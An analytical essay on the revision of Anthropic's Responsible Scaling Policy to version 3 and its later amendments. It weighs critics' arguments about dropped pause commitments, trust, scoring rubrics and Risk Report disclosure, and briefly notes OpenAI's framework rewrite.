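Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0, and Williams and Freund summarise his reasoning and the company's. One argument they report is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. This could have given the public a misleading picture of the danger. Staff should find it easier to answer honestly if the consequences are less drastic.

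Test results are often ambiguous. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended. A safety team with results like these can defend calling the risk either low or high, and a rule that attaches severe consequences to one answer will tend to push the team towards the other.

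There is little evidence that this incentive distorted Anthropic's past decisions. The company says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution, as it did with ASL-3. The concern was mainly about the next levels, where the safeguards would cost far more. Version 3.0 did not remove the incentive completely, because declaring a model "highly capable" can still trigger compulsory outside review and, in some circumstances, a delay.

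Anthropic's other main argument is that a careful company can't make the world safe by pausing on its own. If it pauses while rivals continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible to meet. RAND thinks its highest level of security for model weights can't currently be achieved without help from national security agencies.

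Anthropic admits that, because it had left the higher safety levels largely undefined, it could have defined them loosely enough to comply easily. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, since the promise would have stayed in the text and critics would have found the weakening much harder to notice.

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but argue that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Karnofsky writes that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely", but Williams and Freund think Anthropic is doing less to bring it about than its own argument implies it should.

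### The case on broken trust

Critics answer that a company can be right to abandon a promise and still owe something for having made it. Many people took the "public commitment" in version 2.2 to be binding, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic failed to correct them. The company gained credibility from that reading. People who trusted it, or argued for milder regulation because of it, cannot easily undo those decisions.

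A promise is most useful when a company has a reason to break it, because the company needs no promise to do what already suits it. If Anthropic may withdraw a promise whenever competition gets tougher, outsiders should read its new commitments as statements of its current intentions.

Withdrawing one promise could greatly reduce readers' trust in the others. Suppose readers think a company is equally likely to drop one in ten of its burdensome promises or eight in ten. They then expect it to keep the next one 55% of the time. If it drops that one, the higher rate becomes eight times as likely as the lower, and their expectation for the next promise falls to about 28%.

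The drop should be smaller in Anthropic's case, because it changed the text openly, gave reasons and did so before the promise had forced it to pause. Companies that quietly break a rule deserve a harsher judgement. The figure also applies only to promises that are hard to keep. Publishing a Risk Report is fairly easy, so Anthropic will probably keep doing it. Outsiders have more reason to doubt that it would delay a valuable model under the competitor provisions.

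### Why Williams and Freund changed their minds

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A release without adequate safeguards would have broken the old policy, drawing public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. They doubt that admitting to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report would have the same effect.

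Their view became more positive when they compared the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also value Anthropic's explanations of its decisions, which they say no other frontier company provides in a structured way, and its coverage of models that only its staff can use.

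The comparison leaves out some intermediate options. Anthropic could have kept the promise at thresholds where it expected it could meet the required standard, and made the standard a recommendation only at the others. It could also have added Risk Reports and kept the promise, though if the incentive argument is right, those reports would have been less candid. Williams and Freund propose further commitments that wouldn't depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals and board approval before the release of very capable models.

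They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the disclosure. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Their verdict depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how its competitors respond.

### What the promise was worth

Williams and Freund were less troubled than other critics partly because the promise had always had an escape clause. In version 1.0, the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 broadened it so that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

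To find out how much version 3 took away, an analyst can compare what each version requires when Anthropic has a dangerous model and the safeguards aren't ready.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model | Pause | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a less capable model that still reaches a threshold | Pause | No duty to delay |
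| A rival is at the threshold with weaker safeguards | May lower its safeguards, and must press for regulation | No duty to delay |
| Every relevant rival can show that its "highly capable" models are safe | Pause until it meets its own standard | Delay its own such models until it matches the rivals |
| Anthropic can't tell how safe its rivals are | Pause | No duty to delay |

When a rival was already being reckless, the old promise was worth little, so Anthropic gave up little. The greatest loss is in the last row, where the default has reversed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to hold back unless it judged that a rival's conduct released it. Under version 3.4, it may go ahead unless it has strong evidence about its position or its rivals' safeguards. The default matters more than the exceptions because, as Anthropic concedes, in many cases it won't have enough information to determine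 whether a competitor scenario applies.

Even so, the promise probably wouldn't have led to a long pause. Anthropic would have judged for itself whether the escape clause applied, and it could amend the policy at any time, which it did before it needed the clause. Version 3.0 states that the feared situation, in which a careful developer stops while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen".

The promise made unsafe releases more embarrassing and preparation more urgent. For example, Anthropic built classifiers to meet its ASL-3 standard. A promise can be useful in this way even if its maker would break it in the hardest case. The Roadmap is supposed to create the same pressure, but missing one of its goals doesn't delay a product.

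The new commitments have a related weakness. Anthropic says it will maintain its ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what its competitors do, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether it would pause if it failed to maintain them. The old policy stated a consequence for such a failure. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its competitor provisions don't cover, which leaves the decision open.

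Version 3 therefore did weaken the restraint on Anthropic, but by less than the old text suggests.

### Why a fixed rubric handles this badly

A fixed rubric can overrate the promises a revision removes and underrate the disclosures it adds. A clear promise gets full marks however unlikely the company is to keep it, while a new instrument, such as a public list of safety goals, may not fit any criterion. Similarly, a checklist could still count METR's element for halting development as present in version 3.4, because Anthropic promises to delay models in two narrow situations.

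A rubric that gives points for a halting condition could even have rewarded the option that Anthropic rejected, which was to keep its promise to pause but define the higher safety levels so loosely that any safeguards would meet them.

SaferAI does not appear to have published a score for version 3, so nobody can yet check how the change scores under its rubric. Anthropic should earn some credit for Risk Reports under the existing criterion for publishing risk assessments, but its marks for firm conditions on development would probably fall.

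An analyst can make the disagreement explicit by multiplying the value of each commitment by the chance that the company will keep it. Suppose a fully reliable promise to pause would be worth 20 points. If there is a 50% chance that the escape clause doesn't apply, and a 60% chance that Anthropic would then pause, the promise is worth 20 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6 points. If reliable disclosure is worth 10 points and Anthropic is 80% likely to provide it, the new commitment is worth 8 points, and the revision gains 2. Someone who thought Anthropic was 90% likely to pause when the escape clause doesn't apply would value the old promise at 9 points and conclude that the revision lost 1.

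Their disagreement is then about what Anthropic is likely to do, which the break-even weight can't settle. The numbers also leave out the pressure to prepare, so the analyst should add an allowance for it.

When analysts discount promises by the probability that a company will keep them, a company with a terrible reputation loses almost nothing in the score by dropping one. If analysts reported only the discounted score, they would be lenient towards the companies that deserve it least. They should therefore also publish a verdict on the text alone, and explain the probabilities they used.

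### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

A company can weaken a disclosure-based policy by changing what it discloses, when, and to whom. Anthropic revised version 3 four times in its first five months.

| Version | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Clarifies the AI research threshold and says Anthropic may pause in other cases too | Clearer, with no new duty to pause |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over external review | Stronger |
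| 3.3 (May 2026) | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Incomparable |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Rewrites the AI research threshold and changes the rules for Risk Reports | Mixed |

The weapons threshold became easier to reach in one way and harder in another. In version 3.0, a model reached it by significantly helping a capable team make a weapon far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In version 3.4, harm comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model has to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. A model that significantly helped such a team without replacing its experts might have reached only the old threshold.

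The AI research threshold is also hard to compare across versions. Version 3.0 set it at two years' worth of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, in a single year. Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, even if progress hasn't doubled. The threshold is also reached if progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI. If that fastest rate was higher than the 2018–2024 average, this second test is stricter than version 3.0's.

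Anthropic also decided that steady progress won't count toward the threshold, even if AI tools are all that keeps it from slowing. If the rate of progress would have halved without those tools, they would be doubling the pace of research, but the overall rate would look normal. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. That aim is coherent, but the threshold also determines when expert review of a heavily redacted Risk Report becomes compulsory, so a higher bar could postpone that review.

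The changes to the Risk Reports are easier to judge. Anthropic now has to disclose each redaction in the public version, which is a clear gain. It used to have to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, but now it has to show it to at least 200 employees. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. This is a weaker check, because fewer employees may see the full report and be able to object if the public version hides too much.

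Version 3.4 also lets a Risk Report describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used the whole allowance for its next report, which it published on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July. The allowance should prevent rushed analysis, and the policy still requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. But a model released in those 30 days that isn't significantly more capable could go without any analysis until the following report.

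### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI may soon give analysts another case. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the rewrite and puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. The rewritten framework is not known to be public. In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its safety decisions. If the new framework uses the same wording, the group could lose its guaranteed role. OpenAI also reports that it has paused internal training and held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model to meet its safety standards, which is some evidence that a leading developer will stop on its own, at least briefly. When the new text appears, analysts should first check whether OpenAI still promises to halt development at the Critical level or only describes the pauses it has chosen to make.
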